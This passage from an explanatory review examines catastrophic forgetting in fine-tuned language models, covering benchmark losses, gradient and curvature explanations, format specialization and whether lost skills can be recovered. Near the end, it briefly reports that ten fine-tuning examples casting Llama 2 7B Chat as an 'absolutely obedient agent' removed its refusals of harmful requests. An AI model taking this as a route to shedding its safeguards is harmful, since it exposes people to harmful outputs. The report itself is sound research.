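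| BLOOMZ 1.7B | Yes | 28.7 → 24.5 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 48.3 → 45.0 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | Yes | 30.0 → 24.3 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 56.2 → 47.0 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | Yes | 33.1 → 25.6 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 59.2 → 49.2 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | No | 29.4 → 24.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 52.8 → 47.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 37.3 → 24.1 | 41.4 → 27.6 | 58.7 → 40.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | Yes | 39.3 → 29.9 | 44.5 → 37.6 | 60.1 → 53.7 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that forgetting gets worse as models grow from 1 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, for instance, their $FG$ measure of relative loss rises from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ to 18.4% for the largest. But after fine-tuning, every BLOOMZ model scores within about a point of the 25% expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models lost more mainly because their initial scores were higher.

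Reading comprehension, which like MMLU was tested with four-option questions, is a better test of the size claim because most of the models still scored well above chance at the end. BLOOMZ 7.1B fell from 23.8 points above chance to 8.1, so it kept about a third of its skill, while the 1.1-billion-parameter version kept about a fifth. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in seven newer models of 4 to 80 billion parameters. Together with the direct-answer scores of Flan-T5 XXL, these results suggest that a larger model may keep somewhat more of its skill, but that size doesn't reliably protect against forgetting.

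The evidence that encoder-decoder models forget more is also mixed. Luo and colleagues base this claim on a comparison of mT0 3.7B, an encoder-decoder model, with BLOOMZ 3B, a decoder-only model. The six reasoning tests support it: guessing would average roughly 37%, and mT0 lost nearly all its accuracy above that level while BLOOMZ lost about half. On MMLU, both models ended below the 25% expected from guessing. On reading comprehension, mT0 kept slightly more of its above-chance accuracy than BLOOMZ (34% against 27%). Smaller versions of the two models had similar relative losses. The two families also had different pretraining, so even the difference in reasoning may have nothing to do with architecture. It would be premature to blame Flan-T5's large losses on its encoder-decoder design.

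Evidence on whether earlier instruction tuning reduces later forgetting differs between pairs of models. Alpaca lost much less than LLaMA on all three kinds of test. LLaMA's scores collapsed during the first of the five tasks, and Luo and colleagues infer that a model without instruction tuning may be less able to retain knowledge. BLOOMZ, however, lost more than BLOOM, and its considerable lead shrank to 1 or 2 points on each test.

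The prompt format may have favoured Alpaca. Every training example began with a preamble from Alpaca's training, "Below is an instruction that describes a task", so Alpaca had already been trained on a format that was new to LLaMA. Since the other pair of models showed the opposite result, this experiment doesn't establish that instruction tuning protects a model from forgetting. Luo and colleagues also used only one task order, and a different order could change the amount of forgetting.

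### Losses in current models

Flan-T5, BLOOMZ and LLaMA date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models have had far more training. They still forget. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their instruction-tuned starting checkpoints. Sixteen were popular downloads that other groups had trained for mathematics or programming, all starting from Qwen2.5 models. Tang and colleagues trained the other three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

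| Fine-tuned for | Ability tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following checkable instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Introducing the answer in the question's language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Programming | Following checkable instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Programming | Answering the last question in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Programming | Reading comprehension in English | 86.1 | 62.5 |
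| Nutrition | Recognising that a query is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The mathematics and programming models gained much more on their target tasks than Flan-T5 did. For example, average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, so many users would accept some loss elsewhere. But the losses in individual models can be extreme. One 14-billion-parameter programming model dropped 73.4 points on answering questions in a conversation.

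Tang and colleagues report an average loss of general ability of 33.2 points across eleven tests. The two nutrition tests, with drops of about 76 points each, raise this average considerably. The average loss in the other nine tests, which were of mathematics and programming models, is about 24 points.

Some of the same models lose much less in other tests. OpenThinker3 7B, one of the mathematics models here, forgot the answers to only 8.4% of Harmon and colleagues' questions. Those questions mostly test knowledge and reasoning, whereas the largest losses in the table are in how a model responds: whether it follows a constraint, uses the right language or detects that a request doesn't fit. A model can apparently keep most of its knowledge and still become much worse at following instructions.

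The nutrition models are the closest modern parallel to a single-task Flan-T5. Tang and colleagues updated all the weights of Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B over ten passes (1,570 steps) through 40,000 English meal descriptions. The average error of the nutrition estimates fell from 35.3 to 16.4. But the share of requests unrelated to food that Qwen3-8B recognised as such fell from 99.6% to 10.7%, and it responded to the rest by estimating the nutrients of a nonexistent meal.

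Unlike Reynolds's bare prefix, the nutrition prompt told the model to explain itself in the language of the meal description and to identify irrelevant input. The same prompt accompanied the training examples, which were all English descriptions of food, so the models had thousands of chances to learn that those two instructions made no difference. Both tests also used this prompt, so they show only that the models stopped following its instructions. A model that answers a French meal description in English might still hold a conversation in French when given an ordinary prompt.

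The scoring was also crude. Tang and colleagues searched each reply for phrases such as "contributes about", which indicate an English nutrition estimate, and counted any reply without them as a success. The final score of 1.9% is strong evidence of failure, because nearly every reply contained such a phrase. The starting score of 77.3% is less certain, because English replies in other words would also have counted as successes.

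Milder training gives smaller losses. Thede and colleagues trained their seven instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, once through 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical and half general. After legal training, the Llama models lost an average of 13.5% of their starting score for following instructions, and the Qwen models lost 2.1%. Llama's losses on multilingual tests reached 29.4%. Gemma's tendency to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores barely changed on a standard knowledge test and in following instructions, but its multilingual score dropped by 16.4%.

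Models can also lose skills they have only recently learned. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) taught models mathematics and then law. Llama 2 7B lost nearly all its mathematics while learning law. Qwen3-1.7B did far better in a run with a low learning rate, chosen to preserve mathematics. Its average scores in both subjects were only slightly below those of a method designed to limit forgetting. The two runs differ in several ways, so the contrast can't be attributed to the model alone, but the Qwen run shows that ordinary fine-tuning can sometimes avoid severe forgetting.

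### Does narrow training data cause the loss?

Further training does not always make Flan-T5 worse at other tasks. Kim and colleagues took 1,060 tasks from the data behind Flan-T5 and had a larger model write a chain of thought for each example. They then trained Flan-T5 XL and XXL on the resulting 1.84 million examples. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were not among them. These are the average scores on that benchmark:

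| Starting checkpoint | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | 37.1 → 36.2 | 34.1 → 38.4 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 41.0 → 42.6 | 38.6 → 42.2 |

Only one of the four averages fell, by one point, although the new data contained no examples with direct answers. Scores on individual tasks varied more. With direct answers, XXL did at least as well as before on 15 of 23 classification tasks, but its accuracy at identifying geometric shapes fell from 21.2% to 10.4%.

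Kim and colleagues also tested the models on five tasks they had been trained on, and accuracy rose on all five. As they point out, this is weak evidence against forgetting because Flan-T5 had already trained on the same tasks. The new training gave the model more practice at them, and adding unfamiliar tasks might have had a different effect.

Fu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both trained Flan-T5 XL to write out its reasoning, and both tested it on BIG-Bench Hard. Fu and colleagues trained on GSM8K, and the model's chain-of-thought score fell from 35.8% to zero. In Kim and colleagues' study, the score rose by 4 points. They used about 14 times as many examples, so the amount of new data cannot explain why the GSM8K model did worse. The variety of the data is a more likely explanation.

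Two differences between the experiments make the contrast look clearer than it is. First, Kim and colleagues scored most tasks by ranking the permitted answers, so guessing alone would score well above zero. This exaggerates the gap between the experiments, but it can't explain the improvement, since they scored Flan-T5 the same way before and after training. Second, their tasks came from Flan-T5's original training data. Their data were both broader than GSM8K and more familiar, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of breadth and familiarity.

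Kim and colleagues also tested breadth more directly by comparing training on 10,000 examples spread over the 1,060 tasks with training on 180,000 examples from nine tasks. The smaller but more varied set gave better chain-of-thought scores on BIG-Bench Hard. This fits the view that variety matters more than quantity, but the comparison measures how well a model generalises to new tasks, and they did not track which old abilities each model lost.

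Thede and colleagues found a limit to that explanation. They trained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on either their legal data or an equally large sample of Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset. The general data did not reliably cause less forgetting. Models trained on it followed requested output formats better, but they refused unsafe requests less often and lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning. Removing the general half of the legal mixture helped some abilities and hurt others.

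These results are compatible if the breadth of the training data matters most when the data are extremely narrow. The worst losses came from data in which almost every answer had the same form: the solution to a school mathematics problem, the value of an unknown, or an English estimate of nutrients. Even the legal data of Thede and colleagues were a curated mixture from several sources. A developer with examples of only one task can therefore expect a serious risk of worse performance on other tasks. Adding variety probably reduces that risk, but once the data are reasonably mixed, their breadth is little help in predicting which abilities will suffer.

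## Why does training on one task damage the others?

Flan-T5 translates, classifies and summarises with the same weights, so an update that improves one of these skills can alter the rest. The harm depends on the direction of the update, its size, and how sensitive the other skills are to it.

### The effect of one training step

Let A be the target task and B a task that the model can already do. The gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ list how fast each task's loss rises as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent on A, with learning rate $h$, changes the weights by $\Delta = -h\,g_A$. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives the new loss on B:

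$$
L_B(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_B(\theta) + g_B\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_B\,\Delta
$$

Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Putting in $\Delta = -h\,g_A$ gives the change in B's loss:

$$
L_B(\theta-h\,g_A)-L_B(\theta) \approx -h\,(g_A\cdot g_B)+\frac{h^2}{2}\,g_A^{\top}H_B\,g_A
$$

The alignment term, $-h\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$, depends on the directions of the two tasks' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on A also lowers the loss on B. If they oppose each other, the loss on B rises, and if they are perpendicular, this term is zero.

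The curvature term, $\frac{h^2}{2}\,g_A^{\top}H_B\,g_A$, measures how sharply B's loss curves along the direction in which training on A moves the weights. Where the loss curves upward, this term increases B's loss even if the gradients don't conflict.

A model that is well trained on B is near a minimum of B's loss, where $g_B$ is close to zero. The alignment term is then also close to zero, so most of the damage comes from the curvature term. One step does little damage because $h^2$ is tiny. But after $k$ equal steps in the same direction, the weights have moved $k$ times as far and the damage is about $k^2$ times as large.

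*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that gradient alignment plays a role in forgetting. The paper describes training language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retesting them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition.

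However, the formula describes only small changes to a model's weights, and forgetting requires larger ones. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how small weight changes affected a model's preference for the right answer to each of 64 facts. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes very accurately, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting all failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model. These results are also for plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's updates, the linear model broke down after about ten steps. The formula therefore helps to explain why forgetting occurs, but it can't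 predict how much a full training run will cause.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Task B needs $w_1 = 1$, task A needs $w_1 + w_2 = 3$, and each loss is half the squared error:

$$
L_B=\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2,\qquad L_A=\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-3)^2
$$

Training starts at (1, 0), where B is already solved, and uses A's loss alone with a learning rate of 0.1:

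| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After one step | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| After two steps | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.065 |
| End of training | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the start $g_B$ is zero, so all the damage from the first step comes from the curvature term, which is $\frac{0.1^2}{2}\times 4 = 0.02$. By the second step $w_1$ is too high for B but still rising, so the two tasks' gradients oppose each other. In this step the alignment term adds 0.032 to the damage and the curvature term adds 0.013.

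The model could have solved both tasks, because (1, 2) gives a loss of zero on each. Training doesn't reach that point because A's loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent raises both equally. If the training loss had also included B's error, the weights would have ended at (1, 2). *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) shows that, for linear models in general, training on a new task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. The resulting forgetting ranges from none to arbitrarily severe, depending on the tasks and their order.

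A smaller learning rate would not help here, because training would take more steps to reach the same endpoint. In neural networks it does help, up to a point. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that higher fine-tuning rates cause more forgetting at the same training loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but the gains shrank until halving the rate only doubled the number of steps.

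### The answer format changes first

Much of the early conflict between tasks in a language model concerns the form of the answer. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a multilingual T5, on RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The model had to answer "True" or "False". During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, with one solved example in each prompt. After 300 steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps, it also gave one of these answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

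Wang and colleagues call this format specialization: the model adopts the output format of the training task whatever the prompt asks for. They also trained the model on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test with answers from A to D. The comparison shows how much format matters:

| Test, with one solved example in the prompt | Before | After true/false training | After A–D training |
|---|---|---|---|
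| Entailment (CB) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| Word meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The entailment and word-meaning tests accept "True" or "False" as answers, and training on true/false answers did not lower their scores. Training on lettered answers reduced both scores to zero. Training on a multiple-choice science test is unlikely to have erased all knowledge of entailment, but answering in the wrong format would produce a score of zero.

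The same thing can happen with a language instead of a label. After training on English-to-French translation, the model answered a request for German in French.

To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels. The answers were still "True" and "False" but no longer depended on the sentences, so the model could learn only the format from them. The researchers then computed the gradient on the same inputs with the real and the shuffled labels. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. At step 400, the similarity was about 0.2. The earliest updates therefore teach the model to write "True" or "False", but teach it little about when each answer is correct.

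A likely reason is that every example trains the model to produce the same two words, whereas the updates specific to individual sentences differ and partly cancel out. On a trivia question, raising the probability of "True" lowers the probability of the correct name, so the two gradients in the formula oppose each other from the first step.

Wang and colleagues left Flan-T5 out because its instruction tuning had already covered many labelled datasets, including those they used to test unseen tasks. Their diagnosis therefore comes from models without instruction tuning. One was an 11-billion-parameter T5 1.1 model, from the family that Flan-T5 builds on. True/false training cut its trivia score from 34.2 to almost zero. Flan-T5 was trained to switch between formats on request, which might make it more resistant. But the Flan-T5 models trained by Reynolds and by Fu and colleagues scored below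 chance, which suggests that Flan-T5 has the same weakness.

Format specialization is probably not the whole explanation, and Wang and colleagues call it only "one important cause" of forgetting. They designed ProMoT to address it by first storing the format in a removable prompt, and a model trained this way kept its trivia score.

### Tokens that are missing from the new data

The output layer of a language model suggests how training on a few words can suppress all the others. At each position, the model computes a vector $x$ that summarises the context. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_t$, called its output embedding, and the product $x\cdot w_t$ is the token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_t$ that add up to 1. If the correct token is $y$, the gradient for each output embedding is

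$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\left(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)x
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves the correct token's embedding towards $x$ and all the others away from it. A token that is sometimes correct gets pushes in both directions, but a token that never occurs in the new outputs gets only pushes away.

These pushes are tiny, because $p_t$ is tiny for most tokens. Adam enlarges them. It divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If the gradient keeps the same sign and about the same size $|g|$, the length of each step is roughly

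$$
h\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}
$$

With the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces 91% of a full-sized step, nearly as much as a gradient a thousand times larger. Small but consistent gradients can therefore move the embeddings of absent tokens a long way.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested whether this movement causes forgetting. They trained several English-centred or general models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much the models' loss rose on English text and code. Then they repeated the training, freezing one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output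 embeddings, removed at most 12%.

The paper's title overstates the role of these embeddings by saying that forgetting "lives" in them. In four of the five models, freezing a group of body weights with larger gradients removed more of the forgetting (37% to 57%), but it also cut the learning of Korean by 9% to 41%. Changes to the output embeddings of absent tokens are better described as the part of the damage that developers can avoid with little loss of learning on the new task.

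Han and colleagues avoid this by raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. In the example above, the gradient of $10^{-7}$ then produces only 0.1% of a full-sized step, while a gradient of $10^{-4}$ still produces half of one. This change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, without reducing learning in the main runs. Pythia-410M was erratic, however, and learned 7% less on average over six runs. An eighth model, the smallest, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it. Freezing the embeddings of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data worked about as well in most models, which supports the view that rare and absent tokens are responsible.

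Korean is an extreme case for models trained mostly on other text. At 63% of the positions in the old test data, the correct token was rare or absent in the Korean data, compared with 56% for code and 34% for mathematics. Forgetting followed the same order. Pythia-1.4B's loss rose by 0.51 after training on Korean, 0.08 after code and 0.06 after mathematics. But the Korean runs used a learning rate more than three times as high, so part of the gap comes from the training settings.

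The result carries over only partly to instruction data. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of varied English instructions and answers, and on KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. These are the shares of forgetting that each change removed:

| Change during training | Alpaca (English) | KoAlpaca (Korean) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher $\epsilon$ for output embeddings | 6–15% | 30–43% |
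| Attention layers frozen | 7–17% | 16–43% |
| Feed-forward (MLP) layers frozen | 28–45% | 8–48% |

On English instructions, most of the avoidable damage was in the feed-forward layers, and freezing them reduced learning by 4% to 15%. The optimizer change therefore gives little protection against forgetting when the new data use ordinary English vocabulary.

A single classification task differs from both datasets because its outputs may contain only two or three words, so almost the whole vocabulary is absent from them. The softmax argument suggests that output embeddings should matter a great deal in that case, and the process could contribute to format specialization. However, Han and colleagues did not test such a task, and all their models were decoder-only and trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It remains unknown how much of Flan-T5's forgetting occurs in its output embeddings.

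### Sharp loss landscapes

The curvature term implies that a model should forget more if its loss on old tasks rises steeply when the weights move. Researchers call such a loss sharp, and often measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. One was trained only on Alpaca, and the other two were trained on Alpaca and then on either a reasoning dataset or a text-simplification dataset. Their MMLU scores were 40.5%, 33.5% and 23.3%, in that order, while the average of three sharpness measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 and 78.5. The evidence is thin because there were only three models and the differences in sharpness were small. Since the researchers measured sharpness after training, a greater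 mismatch between datasets could have caused both the increased sharpness and the forgetting.

Their training experiment is a better test. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$
\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta)
$$

Each update takes two steps. The optimizer first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Starting from the Alpaca-trained model, Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three datasets:

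| Further training on | Average before | After ordinary training | After SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 51.9 | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Open-Platypus (reasoning) | 51.9 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 51.9 | 45.1 | 48.9 |

SAM prevented nearly all the forgetting on two datasets and more than half on the third. But a SAM update takes about twice as much computation, so to keep the total equal, the SAM models made one pass through the data and the ordinarily trained models made two. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making half as many updates. SAM also flattens the loss on the new data, whereas the formula uses the curvature of the loss on the old task.

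*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to the theory by flattening the pretraining loss before any fine-tuning. It reports less forgetting, and finds that both SAM and a high peak learning rate in pretraining reduce the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning takes. This supports a causal role for curvature, at least in small models. The paper also warns that sharpness can depend on how the model is parameterized. In the two-weight example, replacing $w_1$ with $10u$ makes B's loss 100 times as curved in $u$ as it was in $w_1$, without changing which predictions the model can make. Comparing the sharpness of different architectures may therefore mean little.

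### Which layers change most

Researchers have also looked for the cause by measuring where fine-tuning changes a model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the two versions' internal representations stayed nearly identical through layer 56, with a similarity above 0.98, which then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model changed the weights in its final layer about twice as much as those in its early layers.

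Zhao and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting occurs mainly in the top layers, where new information overwrites old features. Their evidence for this is weak. When they swapped blocks of layers between the two versions to see which ones mattered, the largest effect they describe on MMLU was 0.3 percentage points. Training only middle layers preserved the original model just slightly better than training all layers, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 14.54 instead of 14.70.

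A large change in the weights need not have a large effect. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) also finds that weight changes grow towards the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlate best with performance gains. Freezing experiments such as those of Han and colleagues are more informative because they test what happens when a change is prevented. Neither layer-by-layer study establishes where Flan-T5 loses its abilities when fine-tuned on one task. Zhao and colleagues studied only decoder-only models, and instruction tuning a pretrained model uses much broader data than fine-tuning on one task.

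### Do small models lack room for both skills?

Fu and colleagues hypothesize instead that small models lack room for many skills. The two-weight example shows that forgetting can happen without such a shortage. If a real model keeps both skills when trained a different way, lack of room didn't cause its forgetting.

Most of the forgetting in Flan-T5 XL came before most of its improvement in mathematics. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which the new skill displaces the old ones for lack of room, because we would then expect the losses to grow as the model learned more. The chain-of-thought score of Flan-T5 XXL also fell, even though that model has 44 times as many parameters as Flan-T5 Base.

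Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained mT5 on true/false entailment, on English-to-French translation, and on a mixture of the two. None of these datasets teaches trivia. The trivia scores here are for prompts with four solved examples:

| Training | Entailment | English to French | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Entailment only | 92.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Translation only | – | 41.8 | 3.2 |
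| Both | 90.3 | 41.3 | 17.8 |

The 13-billion-parameter model had room for entailment, French and trivia together. A model short of capacity should forget more when it has to learn two tasks instead of one, but this model learned both entailment and French nearly as well as it had learned each alone, and kept almost all of its trivia score. Its English-to-German translation and summarising scores still fell to almost zero. The much smaller Flan-T5-Base also kept its entailment skill when Reynolds mixed entailment examples into its algebra training.

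Capacity does become a limit when a model has little to spare. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their original training data. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. Without a strong penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot a great deal, much as in the two-weight example.

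The same researchers used a similar penalty when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and the model's general knowledge scores hardly fell. An instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters can have room for a demanding new skill. All sizes of Flan-T5 went through the same number of pretraining steps, so the smallest versions had the most training per parameter and are the most likely to be near their limit.

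Larger models do not always forget less. Li and colleagues found that after training on Open-Platypus, Llama 2 7B fell from 40.5% to 31.1% on MMLU, while Llama 2 13B fell from 48.2% to 28.2%. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, barely changed, but it had started at 23%, below the score expected from guessing.

When size does help, it may do so by reducing conflict between gradients. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks of different widths on a mixture of common and rare tasks, and inserted examples of a rare task at long intervals. Narrow networks learned some of it each time but lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed, even though they could represent a solution. Wide networks retained more between insertions and gradually learned the task. Huang and colleagues explain that a wide network can fit the common tasks so well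 that their gradients become weak and stop overwriting the rare one. They also found less gradient interference in the larger of their language models, which ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

Capacity and interference are therefore partly the same explanation, because tasks compete for the same weights when a model has little spare capacity. But the wide networks in these experiments were still trained on the rare task occasionally, while fine-tuning on one task includes no examples of the old ones. A larger model may lose the old tasks more slowly, but nothing in the training data restores what it loses.

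## Is the lost ability erased or only hidden?

When a fine-tuned model fails at an old task, training may have erased the ability from the weights, or it may only have hidden it, so that the weights still contain the ability but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that this distinction is older than language models. Psychologists distinguish what a person has stored from what the person can access, and early neural networks relearned forgotten material faster than they had first learned it.

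If an ability is only hidden, a different prompt, a little retraining or a small change to the weights should bring it back. Retraining on some old examples should also restore answers that those examples don't contain. If the ability is gone, the model should need about as much training to relearn it as a model that never had it. Recovering the ability is good evidence that it was hidden, provided the recovery method didn't supply the missing knowledge. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was erased, because another method might have worked.

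### Answers that are not valid labels

The first clue comes from Reynolds's entailment test, where Flan-T5-Base scored 16.5% after training on equations, about half of what a model would get by guessing or by always giving the same label. Many of its outputs may not have been labels, which is a simpler explanation than the model systematically choosing the wrong ones. If its valid answers were only as accurate as guesses, about half of its outputs were invalid.

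This is an inference from the score. Reynolds, writing as MarioBarbeque, gives a usage example in *flan-t5-base-nli-only-catastrophic* for the version he trained on entailment. The model writes up to eight tokens of free text, and the expected answer for a true entailment is "yes". If he scored the equation-trained model the same way, it could have answered with a number. Neither the model card nor the paper shows any wrong answers, but he has released the equation-trained checkpoint, so anyone could run it on the test questions and count the invalid outputs.

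### Changing the prompt or the model's internal state

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan made an early case that the lost ability is only hidden in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. On their account, a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the new task. A prompt that looks less like the new task could then bring back the old behaviour. Palit and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

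Some prompt changes don't help. The mT5 model that Wang and colleagues trained on true/false questions kept answering "True" or "False" even when the prompt included a solved trivia question. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) added worked examples to the prompts of a fine-tuned model, and its accuracy fell by an average of 14.67 points.

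Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on six tasks in a row, including summarising meetings and completing code. They tested the model's general knowledge in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model completes a plain statement, so "The capital city of Japan is" should lead to "Tokyo". In the instruction form, it chooses from a numbered list, where the correct answer is "4". After the six tasks, average accuracy on four general benchmarks had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.93 points in the knowledge form.

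The researchers ranked the permitted answers by probability, so invalid outputs can't explain the drop. The model still favoured "Tokyo" as a continuation but had become worse at matching it to the right option. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can keep knowledge while becoming less able to use it on request. But the forgetting in this case was mild, so the result doesn't show that knowledge would also survive a collapse like Flan-T5's.

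They then looked for the part of the model's internal state that represents an instruction. They ran the model on prompts with worked examples of a task and averaged the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Next they shuffled the labels in the examples, which usually made the model answer wrongly, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer formed a set $S$ of ten. Their average outputs $\bar h_{lj}^{c}$, where $l$ is the layer and $j$ the head, add up to the instruction vector for task $c$:

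$$
\theta_c=\sum_{(l,j)\in S}\bar h_{lj}^{c}
$$

Adding such a vector to the model's internal state raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions, without worked examples, from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was doing well cut accuracy from 52% to zero. The vector can therefore switch a skill on and off, but these figures don't measure recovery after forgetting. Jiang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning barely changed the vectors and that adding them back restored the corresponding skills. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds specialized patterns that overshadow the old ones.

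### Retraining on part of the old data

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test in which retraining could not supply the missing answers. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those same people, and after that on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

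To test whether the facts were still there, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the tested facts would score close to zero, because the retraining questions did not contain them. The checkpoint from step 150 recovered to nearly 100%, and the final one to 96%. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, especially since these scores are based on the whole answer being correct, while the 10% figure is based on only the first token.

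However, the retraining used half of the original questions, which cover about 50,000 people. The experiment therefore shows that the facts were still stored, but not that a developer could recover them with only a little retraining.

In a second experiment, which used far less data, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its score for refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Ten passes over ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, raised the score to about 99%. But a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well on this test, so this training may not have restored the original judgement about which requests to refuse.

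They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a sequence of eight tasks. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded while the model trained on a later one, without any retraining on the earlier task.

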